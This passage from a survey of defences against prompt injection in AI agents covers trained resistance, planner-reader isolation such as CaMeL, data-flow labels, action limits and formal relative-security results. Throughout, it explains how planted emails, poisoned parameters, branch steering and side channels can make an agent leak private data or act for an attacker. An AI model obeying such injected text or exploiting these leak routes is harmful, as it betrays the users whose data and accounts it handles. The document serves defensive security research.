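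RAISED tries to avoid this by teaching the model to act as though the injection were absent. A frozen copy of the model first invents tasks, including many in which a tool result contains a step the agent really does need to take. It solves them and records the probability it gave to each possible next token. In a separate role, without seeing the user's request, it writes injections and places them in the tool results. A second copy, the student, then learns to reproduce the recorded probabilities, sometimes from the clean text and sometimes from the text with the injections added. The training minimises

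L = Σᵢ KL( qᵢ ‖ pᵢ ),

where qᵢ is the frozen copy's probabilities for token i after clean text, and pᵢ is the student's after either version. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the inbox task, the student would learn to continue from the inbox with the planted email exactly as the original model continues from the inbox without it.

The clean examples keep the student close to the original model. On 500 harmless questions, the student's probabilities moved 29 times less than under preference training with the same data, and 44 times less than under ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers say this movement may contribute to the loss of usefulness, but they do not claim that it causes it.

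The comparison of RAISED with other defences used Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google. SecAlign++ is a newer version of SecAlign in which the model writes its own preferred answers.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
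| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| Spotlighting | 43.9% | 80.4% | 55.8% | 54.6% | 61.7% |
| Detector | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% | 37.9% | 60.0% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

These results support training over screening. The detector stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent then completed fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence. Both trained models resisted nearly every attack and completed more tasks. The two trained models differed most on AgentDyn, where some outside text contains instructions that the agent should follow. SecAlign++ lost 16 percentage points there, and RAISED lost less than two.

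RAISED's advantage over SecAlign++ is less consistent elsewhere. On AgentDojo, an agent running Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, was equally useful with either method, but RAISED let fewer attacks succeed (0.5% against 4.0%). On five tests of ordinary tool use with no injections, neither method reduced performance much, and on one of them SecAlign++ improved Gemma more than RAISED did. RAISED also reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, which was already hard to attack. None of these attacks were tailored to the defended model, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to it.

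### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The results depend on the surface tested, the number of attempts and whether safeguards outside the model were on. Here, computer use means operating a desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

| Model | Surface | Attempts | Outside safeguards | Attack success |
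|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 | Off | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use and other tools | 15 | On | 8.5% |

The Opus figures come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The Mythos Preview figure comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results. It is about one fortieth of the Opus 4.6 figure under the same conditions, and the two models appeared only two months apart. The Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

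OpenAI's card also reports that in the company's own tests, indirect attacks on Astra succeeded in 0.21% of queries, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, based on 1,810 attacks collected by an outside company, Gray Swan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that test. The number of attempts explains part of the difference between 0.21% and 8.5%. But OpenAI's own tests also use attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker that Astra trained against, so Gray Swan's test is probably a better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

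A good result for one model may not apply to others with a similar name. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's October results, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, the same share as Astra, but 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded. If OpenAI used the same tests for both models, indirect injections succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra. Choosing an agent's model for its price or speed may therefore also affect how well the agent resists injection.

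Comparisons between years are also risky, because companies make their tests harder as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests that recent models nearly always pass. Opus 4.6 stopped every attack in its coding test, but Digital Applied (2026) reports that the newer Opus 4.8 had a 2.09% attack success rate on coding. The rise most likely reflects a harder test, in which the attacker adapted to the model and had 200 attempts at each scenario. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had an attack success rate of 0.41%. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

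### Low rates and repeated attempts

Critics of relying on training object that a low rate is not a guarantee. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The formula shows why it matters whether a published rate is measured per attempt or per scenario. If Fable 5's 0.41% were the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The same figure would be an excellent result if it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded.

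Real attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts a success rate of about 79% against Opus 4.6 after eight tries, but reaching that level took 200. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Repeated attempts still more than quadrupled the success rate.

An attacker can also send one email to many people instead of making many attempts on one person. Shi and colleagues worry most about injections that work across many users, because they take little effort to reuse. If Astra's 0.21% applied to real inboxes, an email that 10,000 assistants read would succeed with about 21 of them. This is only an illustration. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure success in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

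Training a model to treat tool results only as information also does little to stop it from acting on false information. The agent that paid the extra refund used the tool result as information, which the instruction hierarchy permits.

### How training helps the other defences

Supporters of this training reply that every other defence also works better when the model is harder to mislead. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, but it depends on the model respecting the marks. Even if a planner never sees outside text, the model that reads the text for it can follow a planted instruction and return a false summary. A check on actions can block a leak, but the user's task still won't get done unless the model stays on it.

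*Prompt Injection Robustness* reports Anthropic's browser tests, which show how a model's own resistance to attacks combines with outside safeguards. The safeguards cut attack success from 80.41% to 7.43% on Opus 4.6, and from 55.41% to 4.05% on Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. Both reductions exceed 90%, but the remaining risk was still substantial. Attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in only one of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them.

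The two layers do not always combine so well. When attackers had 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 in computer use, the safeguards cut successes by only about a quarter. An attacker who keeps trying has time to find an injection that gets past both layers, so a developer cannot estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the model's failure rate by the safeguards'.

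## The case for keeping outside text away from the model that plans

Screening and training make attacks succeed less often, but neither reliably stops them all. A third group of researchers assumes that some injections will always work, and designs the agent so that a compromised model cannot choose the agent's actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

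Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a defence that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, draw a lesson from SQL injection, which programmers beat by separating commands from input rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. An agent's plan corresponds to the SQL command, so the proposal is to finalise the plan before the agent reads anything from outside.

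### A planner and a reader

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner chooses tool calls based on the user's request and never receives untrusted text. The reader processes that text and has no tools. (Willison called them the privileged and quarantined models.) An ordinary program, the controller, connects the two models, runs the tools, and stores the results under names such as $EMAILS. The planner can use these names in its instructions but cannot read the text they stand for.

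Here is the inbox task under this arrangement, with a colleague called Dana as the recipient.

| Step | Planner's instruction | Controller's action | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch this week's emails and call them $EMAILS | Runs the inbox tool and stores the emails | $EMAILS exists |
| 2 | Have the reader summarise the parts of $EMAILS about the meeting, and call the result $SUMMARY | Gives the emails to the reader and stores its answer | $SUMMARY exists |
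| 3 | Send $SUMMARY to Dana | Replaces the name with the stored text and sends it | The email has gone |

The planted email reaches only the reader, so the planner cannot follow its instructions. If the reader follows them and tries to send private data to the outsider, no data is sent, because the reader has no tools and the controller only stores its answer as text.

Willison allowed one exception, for answers the reader chooses from a fixed list, such as "about the meeting" or "not about the meeting". The controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planner. An attacker can still cause the wrong choice but can't put an instruction in the answer.

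He also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and a single later feature that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted, including anything pasted from an attacker's website.

### A correct plan with a false value

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the summary to the meeting's organiser and doesn't give an address. The planner never reads the emails, so it has to get the address from the reader. The planted email can cause the reader to return the attacker's address instead, and the controller then sends the summary there, even though every step of the plan was correct. Google DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw using a similar request, in which a man's email address and the name of the document he wants are both in a file of meeting notes.

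Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish two kinds of protection. Control flow integrity means outside text cannot change which tools the agent calls, in what order or under what conditions. Data flow security means outside text cannot corrupt the values used in those calls or in checking those conditions. Separating the planner from the reader provides control flow integrity but leaves the data flow open to attack.

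### How CaMeL tracks each value

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes part of this gap. The planner writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags every value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may receive it. A value inherits the tags of whatever it was computed from, so an address that the reader found in an email counts as coming from that email.

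Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags. The policy then allows or blocks the call without using a model.

Suppose the user wants the summary to go to Dana, whose address she gives, with a copy to the organiser, whose address is somewhere in the inbox. A simplified plan would be:

```
emails    = read_inbox(since="Monday")
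summary   = ask_reader("Summarise the parts about the meeting", emails)
send_email(to="dana@firm.example", body=summary)

organiser = ask_reader("Find the organiser's address", emails)
send_email(to=organiser, body=summary)
```

The policy for the email tool might be:

```
policy for send_email(to, body):
    allow if "to" came from the user or is in her contacts
    otherwise refuse
```

The interpreter allows the email to Dana because her address came from the user and is therefore trusted. The summary came from the inbox and is untrusted, but this policy examines only the recipient. When the program reaches the last line, the interpreter traces the organiser's address back through the reader to the inbox. If the address isn't in the user's contacts, the interpreter refuses the call, and the system can ask the user whether to send the email anyway.

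The interpreter cannot detect whether the address is false. It would also block the organiser's real address if she were a new contact, so the user has to step in even when nobody is attacking. Willison worries that people who face constant requests for approval will start approving everything. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool.

A stricter policy can also check who may receive a value. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives the example of refusing to email anything derived from private data to someone with no right to read that data. If the planted email caused the reader to put someone's salary in the summary, such a policy could stop the message to Dana. It could also stop a legitimate summary, because the summary inherits the restrictions on every email the reader received, even those that contributed nothing to the text.

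A plan can contain branches, such as sending one message if the meeting has moved and another if it hasn't. Outside text may affect which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one. The planner has to write code for results it will never see, so developers must describe the format of each tool's output in advance. The separation also helps privacy, because the company that runs the planner receives only the user's request, and a smaller model on the user's own computer can read the outside text. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

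### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches a tool call. With the plan above, it would read the inbox, call the reader twice and email Dana before reaching the last step, which it could not complete. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) adds a check on the whole plan before any of it runs.

CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the routes between them. It labels each point with the tool the program calls there and whether that tool's inputs are trusted. A program called a model checker then tests the map against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. The rule for the email tool would be

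AG( call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted ),

where AG means "at every point on every route". The plan above breaks this rule in its last line. The model checker returns the route that leads there, and CaMeLoT turns it into feedback for the planner, which tries again. The new plan might look up the organiser in the user's contacts instead.

These rules can also cover a whole task, which a policy for a single call cannot easily do. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and has to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens:

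AG( call_create_ticket ⇒ AF( call_resolve ∨ call_escalate ) ).

AF means "sooner or later on every route". The researchers wrote seven rules for this agent and, for each rule, one unsafe plan that breaks it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so its low score was expected.

Some facts are unavailable before the run. For example, the list of people with access to a shared file may not be available until the agent opens it. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo and left the rest to CaMeL. It treats a value as untrusted when it cannot determine whether the value is trusted, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

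Nikolaou and colleagues also ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any injections, using plans from Claude Haiku 4.5. For 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user asked under either system. The two systems made the same decision on 59 of the other 75, but 17 of those decisions were refusals. Both systems therefore blocked more than a sixth of the 97 tasks without any attack. The experiment did not measure how many attacks they would stop.

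### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They ask which narrower agents can, and describe six designs for such agents.

| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. |
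| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text, which can then change the inputs to those calls but not the list. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which a later step combines with the others. |
| Dual LLM | A planner directs a reader that has no tools, and handles the reader's answers only by name. |
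| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the reader, as in CaMeL. |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once it has served its purpose, so that an injection in it cannot affect the final answer. |

How well a pattern works depends on the task. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model judges each file, so an attacker who plants a malicious file can only get it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a fake invoice. Planning in advance gives less protection to an assistant that finds and moves files, because an attacker could use an injection to make it put sensitive files on a public drive with those same two tools.

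Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded that planning in advance would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since outside text should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. An injection could still alter what the assistant writes. For example, if the user asks it to answer an attacker's email, the reply might include confidential information from other messages.

The paper also discusses a coding agent that needs to use outside documentation. The safest design the paper considers converts the documentation into a formal list of functions, with limits such as 30 characters for each name. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper, Willison (2025) wonders whether even 30 characters could carry a harmful instruction.

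Isolation suits tasks whose steps the planner can work out from the request alone. If the user says "do what Dana asks in her email", a planner that cannot read the email cannot work out the steps. When an agent answers questions from a database, an isolated planner also cannot look at the results to decide whether it needs another query. Foerster and colleagues consider tasks whose steps come from untrusted data a fundamental limit on this approach, although they found that computer tasks depend on such data less often than it appears.

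### Poisoned parameters

The false address is an example of parameter poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the agent's choice of tool alone but changes one of the tool's inputs, such as the recipient of a payment. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, built 144 test cases on AgentDojo, each with a clean and an attacked version of the same task. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call that went ahead. The table gives some of their results for agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model.

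| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 92.36% | 25.69% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69% | 43.75% | 29.17% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 27.08% |

CaMeL stopped all but one of the 144 attacks, but the agent using it completed fewer than half of its tasks when there was no attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports that switching on the policies halved CaMeL's task completion in AgentDojo's banking setting. The bill-paying task described earlier helps explain why. A rule against untrusted recipients refuses any payee that comes from a file, whether or not an attacker has altered the file.

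AuthorityFlow, which Wang and colleagues designed, tries to work out which sources the user's request allows to set which values. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file is a proper source for the account number, but a note on an old transaction is not. The system draws up these permissions and freezes them before the agent proposes any values. It then identifies the facts behind each input to a tool call and the text that supports each fact. A fact f with supporting text E passes only if two conditions hold:

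V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ A(E, f).

S is true if the text supports the fact, and A is true if the permissions allow that source to supply it. The call goes ahead only if every fact behind every important input meets both conditions. Removing the first condition raised the attack success rate from 9.03% to 28.47%, and removing the second raised it to 62.50%.

AuthorityFlow is much more useful than CaMeL on these tasks, but it relies on a language model as its verifier. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen as the verifier, attack success rose to 24.31% and task completion without an attack fell to 62.50%. Wang and colleagues say the verifier needs to be more robust against complex deception. The agent also completed few tasks under attack, because blocking a false value doesn't supply the right one. With an added step that proposes a corrected value and runs the check again, completion under attack rose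 to 58.33%.

A false value can also send a program down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and studied it in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it must prepare for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Adverts on a web page could mislead the model that reads the screen and make the agent visit an attacker's site while still following its plan. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to verify each result, but attacks got past both checks. Policies are hard to write for such agents because a click might close a window or authorise a payment, and the tool call contains only its coordinates.

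### Leaks that the tags miss

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret without anyone sending it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three such side channels. If the number of times a plan contacts a website depends on a private number, the site's owner can learn about that number by counting the visits. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals that the condition is met. The time a task takes can also reveal information about private data it depends on. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that even a refusal can leak information if the attacker sees the inputs of the refused call.

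Garby and colleagues identify two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the user's bank balance exceeds a certain amount. If the balance is high enough, CaMeL changes the variable and tags it as secret. If it isn't, CaMeL skips that line and leaves the variable public, even though "no" reveals that the balance is low.

The second leak occurs because ordinary code around the interpreter reruns the program after a failure. Whether a policy refuses a call can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. One answer matters little, but 20 are enough to pick out one number from about a million.

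An attacker who controls only an email cannot write such code into the plan. These leaks therefore happen only if the plan already has the right structure or the attacker has misled the planner through the user's own message. They still weaken CaMeL's claim to strong guarantees, because there is no proof that its tracking is complete.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that a secret cannot influence the public results of any program written in it, unless the program explicitly changes a tag. The proof does not rule out a secret affecting whether the program finishes. In AgentDojo's banking setting, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without its policies.

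A proof about how tags spread doesn't establish that the initial tags were right. Narisetty and colleagues consider this a neglected weakness. For instance, text that the user pastes from elsewhere gets a trusted tag. In FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, a value counts as trusted if a developer forgets to tag it.

### Text that misleads a person

Dana will read a summary written by a model that has read the planted email. The plan ensures that the summary goes to her, but not that it is true. The summary might give the wrong date for the meeting or ask her to approve a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it could also contain a new injection, which would matter if Dana uses an assistant to read her own mail. A similar problem can arise in a system of several agents, where one CaMeL agent's untrusted data can become another's instructions.

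Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer to the user. They propose scanning each answer for suspicious links, planted instructions and statements that contradict the task. Their proposal reintroduces a detector, with the false alarms and missed attacks that detectors have elsewhere.

Willison suggested a firmer rule of allowing only links and images from approved sites. A web address can contain private data, which leaks as soon as the user clicks the link or the image loads. An attacker might also persuade her to copy the data and paste it into a website. Willison is generally sceptical of using AI to detect attacks, but he thought a model that warns users about suspicious copying and pasting might be worth having, since a false alarm would only mean an unnecessary warning.

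## The case for limiting what the agent may do after it has read outside text

A planted email that misleads an AI assistant does little harm if the assistant can't send private data to the attacker. Some security engineers therefore let outside text reach the model and check the tool calls that follow. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly summarizes their position as the view that the breach happens when the agent acts on injected text, not when it reads it.

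Proponents of these limits argue that an action is easier to judge than a text, because an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways, but a payment either exceeds a limit or doesn't. In the article's example, a purchasing agent may pay approved suppliers up to $50,000 per invoice, and a person has to approve anything above $10,000. If an injection causes the agent to try to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, ordinary code blocks the call regardless of the agent's reasoning.

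The code can do this only if the agent submits the action in a fixed format, with the supplier and the amount in separate fields. If the agent wrote "please approve the Acme invoice", another language model would have to interpret the sentence, and an attacker might mislead that model too. The code also needs its own source of facts. To check what the company owes a customer, it should use the balance in the company's accounts, not a sum claimed in an email.

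A valid login doesn't replace such a check. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a login lets an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there.

Fixed rules can still be wrong. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, that sent customer data to an outside server. The researchers had bought the server's domain for about five dollars after its registration expired, but the domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, so a check against that list would have approved the transfer.

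### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest way to limit an agent is to avoid giving it a dangerous combination of abilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The office assistant has all three, since it reads a private inbox, anyone can write to that inbox, and it can send email. If it lacked any one of these, the planted email could not get private data to the outsider.

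Vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the ways an agent can send data out. They have to block more than the email tool, because web requests, images and links can carry data too. People who connect tools from several suppliers can assemble the trifecta without noticing. A single connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, provided all three parts. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them.

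Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant, so the rule is easy to apply to the inbox task.

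| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Result for the meeting summary |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The planted email never reaches the model, but neither does a real message about the meeting from someone new |
| Private data | It works in a test account | It cannot summarise the user's real inbox |
| Outside communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The summary reaches Dana and nothing reaches the outsider |

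The last option suits this task best because the user has already named the recipient. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens an internal system.

Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objected that one of Meta's permitted pairs is unsafe. An agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do damage even without access to private data, for instance by publishing an attacker's false claims on a public page it maintains. He noted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other security measures and says it does not prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

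### Labels that travel with the data

The Rule of Two covers a whole session, so it treats a summary for Dana and a message to a stranger as the same kind of action. To tell them apart, a system has to track the data each one contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it.

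When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label in both respects. Anything that includes untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose a message about the meeting went to the user, Dana and a colleague called Ben, while the outsider's email went only to the user. If each email's readers are its sender and recipients, then a summary of both has the readers

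{user, Dana, Ben} ∩ {user, outsider} = {user}.

FIDES can enforce two policies just before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The second allows the agent to send information only to people who are permitted to read it. Under this policy, Dana could not receive that summary, even if it contained nothing from the outsider's email. A developer can choose to enforce only the first policy, on the assumption that a disclosure is intentional if trusted instructions led to it.

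The first policy is very restrictive in a plain agent, because once the assistant reads one email from outside, its whole context becomes untrusted and it can no longer send anything. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted fields with names, much as Willison's controller does, and leaving trusted fields visible. The planner can then use the trusted parts of each result to choose its next step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups FIDES with CaMeL because both keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

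FIDES can also label a value by how much information it can carry. A policy may then let the planner act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer, much as Willison allowed answers chosen from a fixed list.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without this last feature on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The plain agent in the table tracks labels but hides nothing from the model. The completion rates are simple averages over the four settings.

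| Agent | Policies enforced | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 152 | 84.3% |
| Plain | Yes | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50.0% |

The policies stopped the attacks in both agents, and hiding untrusted fields recovered some of the lost usefulness. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the plain agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

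The zeros need two qualifications. First, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, which the researchers removed after inspecting them. Their reasons for such corrections included the policy permitting the action, as with some Slack messages, and the attack changing only the text of an answer. Second, they labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a developer labelling a real inbox does not know where the attacks will be.

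### Rules for each task and each call

A fixed policy for a tool can be too strict for one task and too loose for another. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, write new rules for each request. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive input, such as the recipient of a payment. It can choose from three kinds of source:

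- the user's request and her identity on the platform
- a source that she names and the platform can authenticate, such as a colleague's signed email
- protected records of her own actions, such as completed orders

When the agent proposes an action that would change something, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value appears in text from a permitted source. Calls that only read data always go ahead. The agent can therefore do some tasks that an isolated planner cannot. If the user says "do what Dana asks in her email", the agent can read the email and use an address from it, but not an address from an outsider claiming to be Dana.

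Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can never reach an input these rules guard, however the attacker words the injection. The proof assumes that the platform's authentication works and that the tools behave as they should. If Dana copied an address from an attacker's message into her own email, the address would presumably pass, because her email is authenticated.

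On AgentDyn, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 49.6% of the time, and the agent completed 46.7% of its tasks when there was no attack. With ROPE, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time and the agent completed 36.7% of its tasks. With DRIFT, PFI and Progent, three other systems that limit actions or data flows, it completed 18.3%, 15.0% and 6.7%. But Lim and colleagues found that an agent using ROPE completed few office tasks under attack. This is probably because ROPE does not keep the model's attention on the user's task.

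*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a check before installation cannot replace one at the moment of action. Its example is a packaged skill with code that always sends an email and written instructions that tell the model what to put in it. A harmless version specifies a fixed template, and a malicious version tells the model to copy in a password. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who examines only the code cannot tell them apart. A check just before the email is sent can examine its actual text.

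PACE makes two checks at that point. It keeps a graph of where data came from and where it went, and looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to a dangerous effect. If it finds one, it proposes a way to cut the path, usually by blocking the call. It also compares the call's effects with permissions drawn from the user's request, which cover things like purpose, budget and expiry. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and it reduced usefulness by at most three percentage points.

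These results do not test PACE's formal guarantee, which covers a strict version in which every final action respects both checks. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a more permissive version, which can restore a call that the graph check has blocked. In their comparison of the components, the permission check produced most of the security gain.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

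All of these systems need someone to define what counts as a leak. The strictest definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider receives depend on the user's private data. It would forbid a calendar assistant from telling anyone when its user is free. A list of permitted disclosures would solve this, but someone would have to write one for every task.

Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses the agent's task as the standard for security. It compares the deployed agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in outside text. The deployed agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also leak.

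More precisely, let σ₁ and σ₂ be two possible values of the user's private data. An agent leaks this pair if an outsider can send it the same content in both cases and observe different behaviour. Relative security requires, for every pair,

agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ reference agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂).

The reference agent may leak the pair in response to a different email. Suppose a user lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An outsider who obtains the calendar through an injection could have learned the same information through an ordinary request, so this disclosure is acceptable. If the injection also extracts a password reset code, the agent fails, because no email would make the reference agent send that code. The office assistant also fails if it obeys the planted email, because the reference agent sends only a summary to Dana.

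This definition can be too permissive. Suppose a task lets an outsider guess a PIN and tells him whether the guess is right. Some guess will distinguish any two PINs, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between them. The definition would therefore count an injection that sends the whole PIN as secure. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case.

### Withdrawing tools before the first untrusted read

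A fence is a rule that withdraws certain tools from the agent when it reads untrusted content. Dongol's main result, the fence theorem, shows that an agent following a fixed plan is relatively secure if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. This holds whatever text the agent's model mistakes for an instruction. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

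The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that neither private data nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys an injection. The outsider sees the content and order of the messages that reach him, but not their timing. A difference in the number of messages does not by itself count as a leak.

The surrounding software must also use a trusted program to run the plan, send every read and tool call through the monitor, and hide refusals from outsiders. Outsiders must not be able to write to any source the system treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers cannot be a trusted source.

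Dongol uses three small agents to show why the timing matters. Each reads an outsider's email and can send messages until its plan locks the sending tool.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Private data already in memory |
| Early | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

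Removing tools after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret may be too late, because the model can obey the email at any point after reading it and may already hold other private data. A monitor can also remove the tools automatically as part of the read, provided they are gone before the text enters the context.

The office assistant's task requires it to send an email after reading the inbox, so blocking its email tool would stop both the leak and the summary. Relative security would not count the missing summary as a failure, because the reference agent works under the same restriction and cannot send the summary either. Even a monitor that refuses every call would meet the standard of relative security.

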